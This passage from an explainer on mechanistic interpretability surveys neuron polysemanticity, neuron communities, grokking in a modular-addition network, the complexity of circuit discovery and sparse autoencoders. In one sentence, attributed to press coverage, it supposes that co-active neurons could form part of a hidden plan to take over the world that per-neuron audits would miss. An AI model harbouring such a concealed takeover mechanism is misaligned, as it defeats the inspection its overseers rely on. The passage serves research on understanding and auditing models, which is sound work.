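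Counting poles also makes the figures look better than counting neurons would. A neuron with one clear job at its positive pole and an unrelated clear job at its negative pole counts as two successes, although it would be polysemantic under the older definition. Even if such neurons count as successes, when 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

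Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend heavily on choices about how to count. Counting weak activations tends to include more loosely related things. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figures also depend on whether an auditor treats closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and he included one partly because early reviewers were confused without it.

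### The companion study

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and made somewhat more careful claims. They grouped each neuron's strong activations into *modes* according to which parts of the network drove the neuron and which parts used its output. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they called some "genuinely polysemantic".

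They then tested how much the neurons' weak activations matter by removing the weakest 92.2% on each run of the model. The loss rose by 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's argument, because many of the untidy responses that make a neuron hard to label are weak. However, the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it can rise only slightly even when the model does much worse on a few unusual inputs.

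The companion also reports a stricter test of its labels than the essay does. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers deleted a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description, they undid 73% of the repairable damage. Random text is an easy comparison, because a model told that a neuron responds to Colorado only has to check whether the text is about Colorado. The 73% is more impressive, because it depends on predicting how strongly the neuron responds to each word, but it covers only the neuron's strong activations.

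The companion describes a neuron for Colorado that also occasionally responds to tornadoes. To count this as one meaning, a researcher would have to show that the network itself uses a link between the two. Thinking of a possible link isn't enough, because people can find something in common between almost any two things. For example, "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", and Colorado has tornadoes.

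### How much does "one meaning" have to cover?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised a similar objection to the essay. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. One of the essay's examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative. If descriptions can be that elaborate, a determined auditor will find a single description that fits many neurons, including some that respond to two unrelated concepts.

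Cammarata answers that neurons often seem polysemantic because the observer has missed what their inputs have in common. He suspected that one neuron in a frontier language model was an arbitrary mixture, since it responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. This is convincing for that neuron because anyone can check the decoding. There is no similar way to check whether "righteousness about bargains" is one concept.

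Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, neurons won't match human concepts one to one. People put cats and cars in separate categories, but a neuron that detects V shapes responds to V shapes in both. Each unit in the retrained network would have one function, but a researcher would have to learn what it is. That is still much easier than separating features in superposition.

The essay attracted attention partly because it reported that about 90% of poles were interpretable in 2026, compared with about 1.7% of neurons in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the essay solid but somewhat overstated, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. They are for different models and use different units. The criteria also differed. A neuron counted as interpretable in 2023 if a short explanation captured over half of its variation, while a pole counted in 2026 if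 it had a single main job.

Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 study, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The weights of GPT-2 XL have not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Someone could separate the two by applying the 2023 test to the new explanations, or the 2026 standard to the old ones.

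Nanda also worries that, even with good labels, researchers may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they have understood all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A list of what each neuron does on its own would not reveal this. The objection is most serious for safety, where rare cases matter most, and less serious for someone who only wants to know how a model completes ordinary sentences.

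Some of the strongest praise for the essay came from OpenAI staff. Mowshowitz quotes two of them comparing its publication to a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The talks are a reason to give more weight to results from groups without a stake in Goodfire, though they don't make the praise wrong.

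Two other studies partly support Cammarata. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellows program at Anthropic, examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron contributes only one concept. If superposition packs together features that rarely occur at the same time, a neuron would seldom have to contribute two of them at once.

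The other study, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), compared neurons with *transcoders*, separate networks trained to imitate a layer using a larger set of features. Many of the transcoders' features were copies of single neurons, and the strongest neuron activations explained most of what the layer computed. But the transcoders also had many interpretable features that didn't match any one neuron. These features varied with the random seed used to train the transcoders, so it isn't clear how many of them belong to the original model.

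### Small groups of neurons

If single neurons are sometimes too small a unit, groups of neurons that regularly work together might be a better one. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, but their results are more modest than the essay's.

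They ran the model on ten million pieces of text and estimated, for each one, which neurons had the most influence on the predicted next word. They then linked pairs of neurons that turned up together much more often than their individual frequencies would suggest, and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into "communities" of up to 128 neurons. The clustering only produced candidates, so they tested each one on new prompts by switching neurons off and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A community counted as explaining a prompt, within some set of layers, if it met three conditions:

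- **Necessity.** Switching off the community's neurons in those layers changes the prediction substantially.
- **Sufficiency.** Switching off the other neurons in those layers, except for a few that are important for a large share of all prompts, leaves the prediction nearly unchanged.
- **Layer necessity.** Switching off the community along with those other neurons changes the prediction substantially. Without this condition, a community could pass the sufficiency test in layers that the prediction doesn't need.

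The clearest example is a community of six neurons that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". The six are spread over six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. The researchers measured changes in the prediction with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. On prompts ending in "an", switching off the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while switching off six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping the six, plus four of the generally important neurons, and switching off everything else in those layers gave a divergence of only 0.053.

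The neurons in this community can largely replace each other. One of them, in layer 14, reproduces most of the effect when the other five are turned off, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. An experiment that removed neurons one at a time would therefore have missed all six. Some communities lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

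Communities passed all three tests within at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A single community passed in at least four layers at once on 8.7% of prompts, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. With a limit of 16 neurons instead of 128, communities still explained at least one layer for 6.7% of prompts.

In these percentages, a prompt counts as "explained" if a small group of neurons accounts for the contribution of some layers while the rest of the network runs as usual. This doesn't mean that researchers can explain the whole prediction. The percentages also aren't an upper limit, because the method will have missed some groups by looking only at the last position in each text and putting each neuron in a single group at a time.

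An AI model sorted the communities by what they seemed to do. It classed 42% as handling common phrases such as "made up", 20% as suppressing particular words, and under 4% as handling retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a network benefits when a small group of neurons is dedicated to a job that is frequent and needs a precise answer, such as closing a bracket. They add that frequent behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find.

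The 10% of prompts and Cammarata's 90% of poles could both be right, because they measure different things. Every neuron might have one clear role, while most predictions depend on hundreds of neurons, so that no small group is enough. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

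### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Superposition and recursive generalization both allow a neuron to respond to several things. They differ in which things the same neuron would respond to, and researchers could test this directly.

For neurons with several modes, researchers could start by measuring how often the modes appear in the same passage and comparing this with modes taken at random from different neurons. The pentagon gives wrong readings only when two features are active at once, so superposition causes the fewest errors for features that rarely occur together. A rate well below chance would therefore favour superposition. Related things, such as cars and motorways, often occur together, so a rate well above chance would favour recursive generalization.

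Retraining the same network from different random seeds would also help. If unrelated features share a neuron simply because they don't interfere, many other pairings would have worked equally well, and a new seed should produce different ones. If features share a neuron because they are similar, the same pairings should tend to return. Only a small minority of GPT-2's neurons have close matches in copies trained from other seeds, which counts somewhat against Cammarata's view. It doesn't refute him, because two networks could divide the same related concepts between their neurons in different ways, and GPT-2 is small by current standards. A better test would compare the pairs of meanings that share a neuron, rather than whole neurons.

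The comparison across sizes is worth repeating in language models. If Cammarata's account is right, a smaller model should have broader concepts, such as one neuron for all legal language where a larger model has separate ones for contracts and court rulings. If superposition is right, neurons in the smaller model should increasingly combine unrelated concepts. The judges should not know which model each neuron came from, and they should judge random mixtures of neurons by the same procedure. If they also found a single meaning for most of the random mixtures, we would learn little about neurons from finding one for 90% of them.

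The most direct evidence for superposition would be the kind of circuit that Cammarata says nobody has found since 2020. A researcher would have to identify a feature that has no neuron of its own, show that the network stores it across several neurons that also have other functions, and show that a later part of the network uses that combination. The extra concepts that transcoders pick up are a natural place to look. Misreadings like the one in the pentagon would also be good evidence if someone could predict from the stored directions which two features, when active together, make the network behave as though a third were present.

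The answer might well differ from feature to feature. Dravid and colleagues propose that a network gives its most useful features their own neurons and packs the rest into shared ones, which would fit both the clean neurons that Goodfire reports and the polysemantic ones that remain. If they are right, what matters is how much of a model's behaviour depends on the features that share neurons, and an audit that counts neurons can't measure that.

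## Why knowing the parts does not explain the whole network

Even if every neuron in a network had one clear job, a list of those jobs wouldn't explain the network's behaviour, because a neuron's effect on the output depends on which other neurons are active and on what later layers do with the result. This is true even of network A, the XOR network with two hidden neurons.

### One formula for each region

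A ReLU neuron is either off, when it outputs zero, or on, when it passes on its total unchanged. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output follows a single linear formula. When a neuron switches, the formula changes. In network A, h1 switches on when the total of the inputs passes 0 and h2 when it passes 1, which gives three formulas:

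| Total of the inputs | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | h1 | x1 + x2 |
| Above 1 | h1 and h2 | 2 − x1 − x2 |

Each set of inputs that shares a formula is a *linear region*. Network B has two, one on each side of the line x1 = x2.

With two inputs, every neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line. A new line that crosses k earlier lines passes through k + 1 regions and cuts each of them in two, so 20 neurons in one layer can make up to 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions. With one output, this network stores only 81 numbers, so a list of the formulas for all its regions could be much longer than the list of stored numbers. With 20 inputs instead of two, the neurons can be on or off in any combination, and the maximum rises to about a million regions.

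Adding layers can multiply the number of regions. As the total of the inputs goes from 0 to 2, network A's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If we double this output and feed it to a second copy of the network as its total, the second copy's output rises and falls once while the first copy's output rises, and once more while it falls, making four sloping pieces instead of two. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies have 20 hidden neurons between them and produce 1,024 pieces, while 20 neurons in a single layer can make at most 211 regions.

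Training doesn't seem to produce anything like this. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that for networks with random weights, under fairly mild conditions, the average number of regions has an upper limit that doesn't depend on depth. They also counted regions on a flat two-dimensional slice through the input space during training, and the count stayed near half the square of the number of neurons, which is 4,608 for three layers of 32 neurons. When they trained networks of this size to memorize random labels for points in a plane, where extra regions should help, the count grew only by a small factor.

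They argue that a network gets exponentially many regions only if its neurons switch on and off many times across the input space. This requires large weights or very well coordinated ones, which training rarely produces. The ten copies of network A have both. The slope of the output doubles with each copy, reaching 512, and each copy's peak is exactly at the far end of the next copy's range.

The experiments used small networks, and the low counts are for two-dimensional slices. A count far below the maximum can still be large. For images of 784 pixels, a single layer of 96 neurons with random weights has 2⁹⁶ regions, a number with 29 digits. The result is a reason to doubt that depth makes networks drastically more complicated than shallow ones of the same size, but an image network still has too many regions for anyone to understand it by reading its formulas one region at a time.

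### Neurons that cancel each other

The formulas change from region to region because the neurons' effects combine. In network A, h2 has no effect on the output until the sum of the inputs exceeds 1. When both inputs are on, h1 adds 2 to the output and h2 subtracts 2.

In Jurafsky and Martin's version of the network, which also has a ReLU on the output, this can make an ablation misleading. These are the results with both inputs on:

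| Neurons switched off | Total at the output | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| h1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| h2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who switched off one neuron at a time would conclude that h2 matters for this input and h1 doesn't. But if h1 is already off, switching off h2 changes nothing. No single number can describe how important h2 is, because the number would be 2 with h1 present and 0 without it.

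For two neurons, testing all four combinations would be enough. But 20 neurons have about a million combinations, and a layer of 6,144 neurons has almost 19 million pairs alone. Researchers therefore usually look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that they propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. Explaining a circuit requires describing how its pieces work together as well as what each one responds to.

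### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave one of the most complete accounts of this kind. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is above 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had a single layer with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which carry information from one position in the input to another. It received each number as one of 113 separate on/off inputs, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6.

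The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the others for testing. It soon got all the training pairs right and most of the others wrong, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations that the trained network adds as follows:

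1. It turns each number into an angle. Each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn, which for k = 14 is about 44.6°. If w is the size of the step, the network represents the number a by two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Going up by 113 makes exactly k full turns and ends at the same angle, so there is no need for a separate step that subtracts 113.
2. The attention heads and neurons add the two angles, using a standard identity from trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A similar identity gives sin(w(a+b)).
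3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.
4. The network does all this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

For k = 14, the number 100 is at 140° and 20 is at 172°. These angles add up to 312°, the angle for 7. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, which scores 1. If all five values of k count equally, the same wrong answer gets a total of 1.4, while the right one gets 5.

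The activations of 433 of this network's 512 neurons closely follow a formula built from the waves for a single value of k. A researcher could accurately label one of these neurons "goes through 42 cycles as the input goes from 0 to 112". But the researcher couldn't tell from 433 such labels that the network does addition. To see that, they would also have to work out how the waves for the two inputs combine and what the output weights do with the result.

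The researchers checked the account by replacing or removing parts of the network and measuring the loss on the task. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that depend on the angle of a + b | 0.00000006 |
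| Remove everything from the output scores except the five waves | 0.00000007 |
| Remove from the activations the ten patterns that carry the five waves to the output | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five waves from the output scores also raised the loss considerably. The third and fourth rows are probably the most convincing results. If the explanation had left out something useful, deleting everything outside it should have made the network worse. The network got better, so the deleted material was slightly harmful, perhaps because it included remnants of the memorized answers.

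The account is still incomplete because it ignores a path that lets information bypass the neurons. Deleting this path at least tripled the loss, although the loss was still tiny and accuracy didn't change.

Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could also see when it formed. It developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the loss on both the training and test pairs stayed roughly flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost the memorized answers. Anyone who tested only the network's answers during those 8,000 passes would have missed the change that later made it generalize.

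A programmer would write this function in one line, as the remainder of a + b after division by 113. Sharkey and colleagues use the case to illustrate how a network's solution can differ from a human one, and note that researchers understood it only in retrospect. But rotation suits a network quite well, because networks already work by multiplying and adding. The training procedure also penalized large weights, which favoured rotation over memorizing because rotation needs smaller weights.

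### From one task to a language model

Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list the modular addition work under toy models, and warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

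Results for language models are much less complete. The five waves account for the addition network's answers on every possible input, from the first layer to the last, while the small groups of neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B accounted for a single layer's contribution on only about a tenth of new prompts.

The comparison is unfair because the language model has to do far more than add two numbers. It also overstates how well the language model is understood, because finding such a group doesn't mean anyone can write down what it computes, as Nanda and colleagues did with their four steps.

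The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues is a closer comparison, because they also deleted everything their method had marked as unnecessary. This raised the loss of their small language model, whereas the similar deletion lowered the loss of the addition network. Some of what they deleted was evidently useful, though it might have been many small contributions rather than one important mechanism.

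Manual analysis is too slow for large models, so much current work aims to automate the search for circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes CircuitLasso, an alternative to methods that intervene on the model's components. The computation it requires grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it connects. This is manageable if researchers choose the places carefully, and far less than trying every combination would require. But a faster search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, and there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any fast method could guarantee this for every network.

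### The smallest explanation is hard to find

Suppose a journal uses a model to accept or reject papers, and the model rejects every paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Together, those two facts guarantee the rejection, so they are a *sufficient reason* for it. For XOR, a sufficient reason must include both inputs, because changing either one changes the answer. If the task is instead "at least one input is on", "x1 is on" is sufficient by itself.

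The journal example comes from Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They asked how the time needed to answer such questions grows with the size of the model. A question counts as easy if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For the hard ones, nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For models with yes/no inputs, they found:

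| Question about the model | Single neuron | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to change the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| How many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is so difficult for networks because it combines two searches. With 100 inputs, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 as a possible reason. Checking one of these choices by brute force means trying all 2⁹⁰ settings of the other 90 inputs. "Harder still" means that researchers believe the problem would remain impractical to solve even with a machine that instantly solved the two problems marked "Hard" at the top of the last column.

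Depth makes at least one of these questions harder. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the individual weights don't have too many digits and a further technical assumption holds.

Sufficient reasons concern a network's inputs, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about its neurons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One problem is to find a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network for a particular input. This is also hard, even for shallow networks. For many of the questions they studied, even finding a circuit close to the smallest is hard.

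If we remove neurons one at a time and stop when every remaining one seems essential, we may still keep neurons the circuit doesn't need. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a toy network that combines the outputs of its parts by XOR. Suppose three of the parts output x2, x1 and x1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the combined output is x2, which is the right answer. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so the method keeps all three. But removing both copies of x1 together still leaves x2, so the circuit needs only the first part.

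### Why a particular network may still be readable

These results show that, if the usual assumptions hold, no fast method can find the smallest explanation for every possible network. Some possible networks encode extremely difficult logic puzzles. With on/off inputs, the neuron h2 in network A computes "x1 and x2", and a neuron that outputs max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x". People can build any logical formula from these two pieces, including such puzzles. A fast method that worked for every network would have to solve all of them. A network trained to recognize photographs or continue text doesn't necessarily encode such a puzzle.

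The table also shows that even some of the most readable models pose problems that are hard in the worst case. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is already hard for decision trees, and counting the inputs that get a "yes" is hard for a single neuron. Worst-case hardness therefore doesn't make a model unreadable. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on the worst case as a limitation, and say they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

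Adolfi and colleagues think the worst case is more relevant in practice than this suggests. They note that current methods for finding circuits often disagree with each other and often return circuits that don't behave like the original network. Hardness would explain this, but so would poor methods, or networks that contain more than one adequate circuit. The addition network shows that at least one trained network has a short explanation that survives demanding tests. People found that explanation without a general method for finding such explanations, and without having to prove it was the shortest. Whether large language models are more like the addition network or the logic puzzles is an empirical question that complexity theory can't answer.

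Researchers can also settle for a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, which Adolfi and colleagues show is easy to find. They start with the full network, which works, and the empty one, which doesn't. They then remove the first half of the neurons in some fixed order, check whether the rest still work, and keep halving the range until they reach a neuron whose removal makes the circuit stop working. For 6,144 neurons this takes about 13 checks. The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary neurons, but the researcher knows that one neuron is essential to it.

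Hadad and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee for particular networks. They join a vision network and a proposed circuit so that both receive the same image, then use neural network verification software to prove that the two outputs stay close to each other for every image within a small distance of the original. They report that circuits tested only on sample images could fail after tiny changes to the image. Their networks are standard test cases for verification software and are very small compared with a language model, but the method shows that a problem that is hard in general can still have a provable answer for a specific network.

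Another approach is to look for a coarser explanation instead of a small circuit. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation, a set of techniques physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a simpler one at a larger scale. For a language model, the coarse description might cover the topic and the speaker, and leave out grammar and individual words. The researchers also want limits on how much the omitted details could change the model's behaviour. Such limits would be valuable because a detail that rarely matters can still determine the output in some cases. For example, a description of network A that left out h2 would be right for three of the four inputs and wrong for the fourth. So far this is a research agenda, and it isn't yet clear which scales are natural for a neural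 network.

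## Why explanations of a network are hard to confirm

Researchers could check their explanation of the addition network against every possible input. For a language model, they can only run a limited set of tests on a sample of text. An explanation that passes those tests may still leave out much of what the network does, and many incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. The explanation may even be an artefact, meaning that the same tool would produce an equally convincing one for a network that had learned nothing.

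### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of the evidence about these problems comes from the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to interpret. If a layer is in superposition, a list of its neurons is too short to describe it, so a sparse autoencoder learns a longer list. Its *encoder* takes the activations x at one position in a text and gives each of a large number of units a strength:

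fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Its *decoder* has a direction dᵢ for each unit, and tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active ones:

x′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts e, b, c and d to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where |v| is the length of v:

|x − x′|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active units, so that only a few are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers often call the units "features", but they still need to find out whether a unit matches anything the network itself encodes.

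In the pentagon from the toy model of superposition, the penalty can push training towards the right answer or the wrong one. Suppose the decoder has learned the five correct directions, each of length 1. When only feature 1 is active, unit 1 can rebuild the activations at a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. Units 2 and 5 could do it together at a strength of 1.62 each, but the penalty would be 3.24λ, so training favours the correct answer. When features 1 and 3 are both active, however, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. Unit 2 can then rebuild the activations perfectly by itself for a penalty of 0.62λ, compared with 2λ for units 1 and 3. Training now favours the wrong answer, and the reconstruction error can't reveal this because it is zero for both answers.

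The penalty also makes the strengths too low. If unit 1 has strength s when the true value is 1, the loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, this minimum is at s = 0.9. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active units directly.

Training doesn't label the units. To label one, researchers usually collect passages that activate it strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) test each label by giving it to another copy of the language model, which then predicts which of 100 passages activate the unit. Half of them do, and the score is the fraction the copy classifies correctly, so guessing would give about 0.5.

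### Thirty-four million units for Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known use of the method is still *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, and in each, fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

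Many of the units had clear and fairly abstract meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Another responded to mistakes in code, including division by zero and the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Most of the units were not copies of neurons. In a random sample of units from the smallest autoencoder, 82% had no correlation above about 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

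These observations show what a unit responds to, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the researchers fixed the strength of the code-error unit at chosen values while the model ran. At three times the unit's usual maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. At a strongly negative value, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault. This is good evidence for the label, because the researchers had based it only on the unit's activity, and it then predicted the effect of changing the unit. They don't claim the unit covers every kind of coding error, and they suspect there are many similar units.

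The dictionary was far from complete. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the units in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were active. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found units for only about 60% of them.

Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing from the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working units to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. They expect that finding all the features in every layer this way would take much more computing power than training the model itself.

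### The unexplained remainder

The unexplained variance would matter less if it were only noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it was, using autoencoders that other groups had trained for the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They measured how much of the error, x − x′, a linear formula could predict from x.

A feature that the autoencoder misses should leave a predictable error. If the model stores a feature along some direction and the autoencoder has no unit for it, the error will contain that direction whenever the feature is active, and a linear function of x can largely predict the feature's strength. Engels and colleagues predicted about half of the error this way, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. Larger autoencoders should be able to learn at least some of this predictable part.

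The other part seems harder to reduce. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, if the number of active units was held fixed. New autoencoders trained on it rebuilt it less well and produced less interpretable units. Leaving it out harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so the model does seem to use it. It may contain information that the model doesn't store along single directions, which a longer list of directions wouldn't capture.

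Training an autoencoder on a narrower range of text can reduce its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same Gemma model. The clinical ones left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. This suggests that they had learned more of the missing features, and that much of the remaining error was the kind that is hard to remove. However, an autoencoder trained on clinical text may be a poor guide to what the model does with a legal contract.

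### Dictionaries against simple instructions

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful for controlling a model. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that tests this by having a model follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept such as baseball. Another model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that never mentions baseball scores zero. They found that simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders, and that telling the model to mention the concept worked best.

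Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal, and their results suggest that poor labels were a large part of the problem. They labelled units with users' tags from Stack Exchange posts. A unit got the label "baseball" if it was active in most posts with that tag and few others. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each unit. Steering with these units then worked nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting.

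They kept only the units that matched a tag best and seemed likely to affect the output, so the result is weak evidence about a typical unit. They also suggest that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That unfairness doesn't matter to someone who just wants a poem about baseball, but it matters more to someone who wants to find out what a model is representing, because asking the model to mention baseball doesn't reveal that.

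### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

Even a complete explanation of a network might not be the only one that fits. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if data can determine a unique value for each of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations, and ask whether the usual tests of a circuit or an algorithm rule out all but one. They trained a network to compute XOR using only two hidden layers of three neurons each, which let them check a huge number of possible explanations.

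Researchers often find a circuit first and then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible part of a network by itself, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fit each neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate results, such as whether both inputs are on. To test a match, they give a neuron the activation it has for a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network, all of which passed every such test.

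Two readings of Network A can pass the same test. In one, h1 is the number of inputs that are on. In the other, h1 is the gate "at least one input is on", which makes the output "at least one, but not both". Suppose only x2 is on, and we give h1 the activation it has when both inputs are on. Now h1 is 2 and h2 is still 0, so the output is 2. The counting reading predicts exactly this, while the gate reading predicts 1. But if we only check whether the output is above one half, both readings pass this swap and all the others.

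The number of surviving explanations therefore depends partly on how strict the test is and partly on how researchers count, since two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that has no effect. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron.

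When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

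Language models learn many tasks at once, so they might have fewer rival explanations than we would expect from their size. Méloux and colleagues accept that results from tiny networks may not carry over to larger ones, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

There is already some evidence of the problem in language models. Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny fraction of neurons can be used to detect when a model is *hallucinating*, or making things up, and that these neurons partly control the behaviour. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested the claim on two other models, each with about 4 billion parameters, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026).

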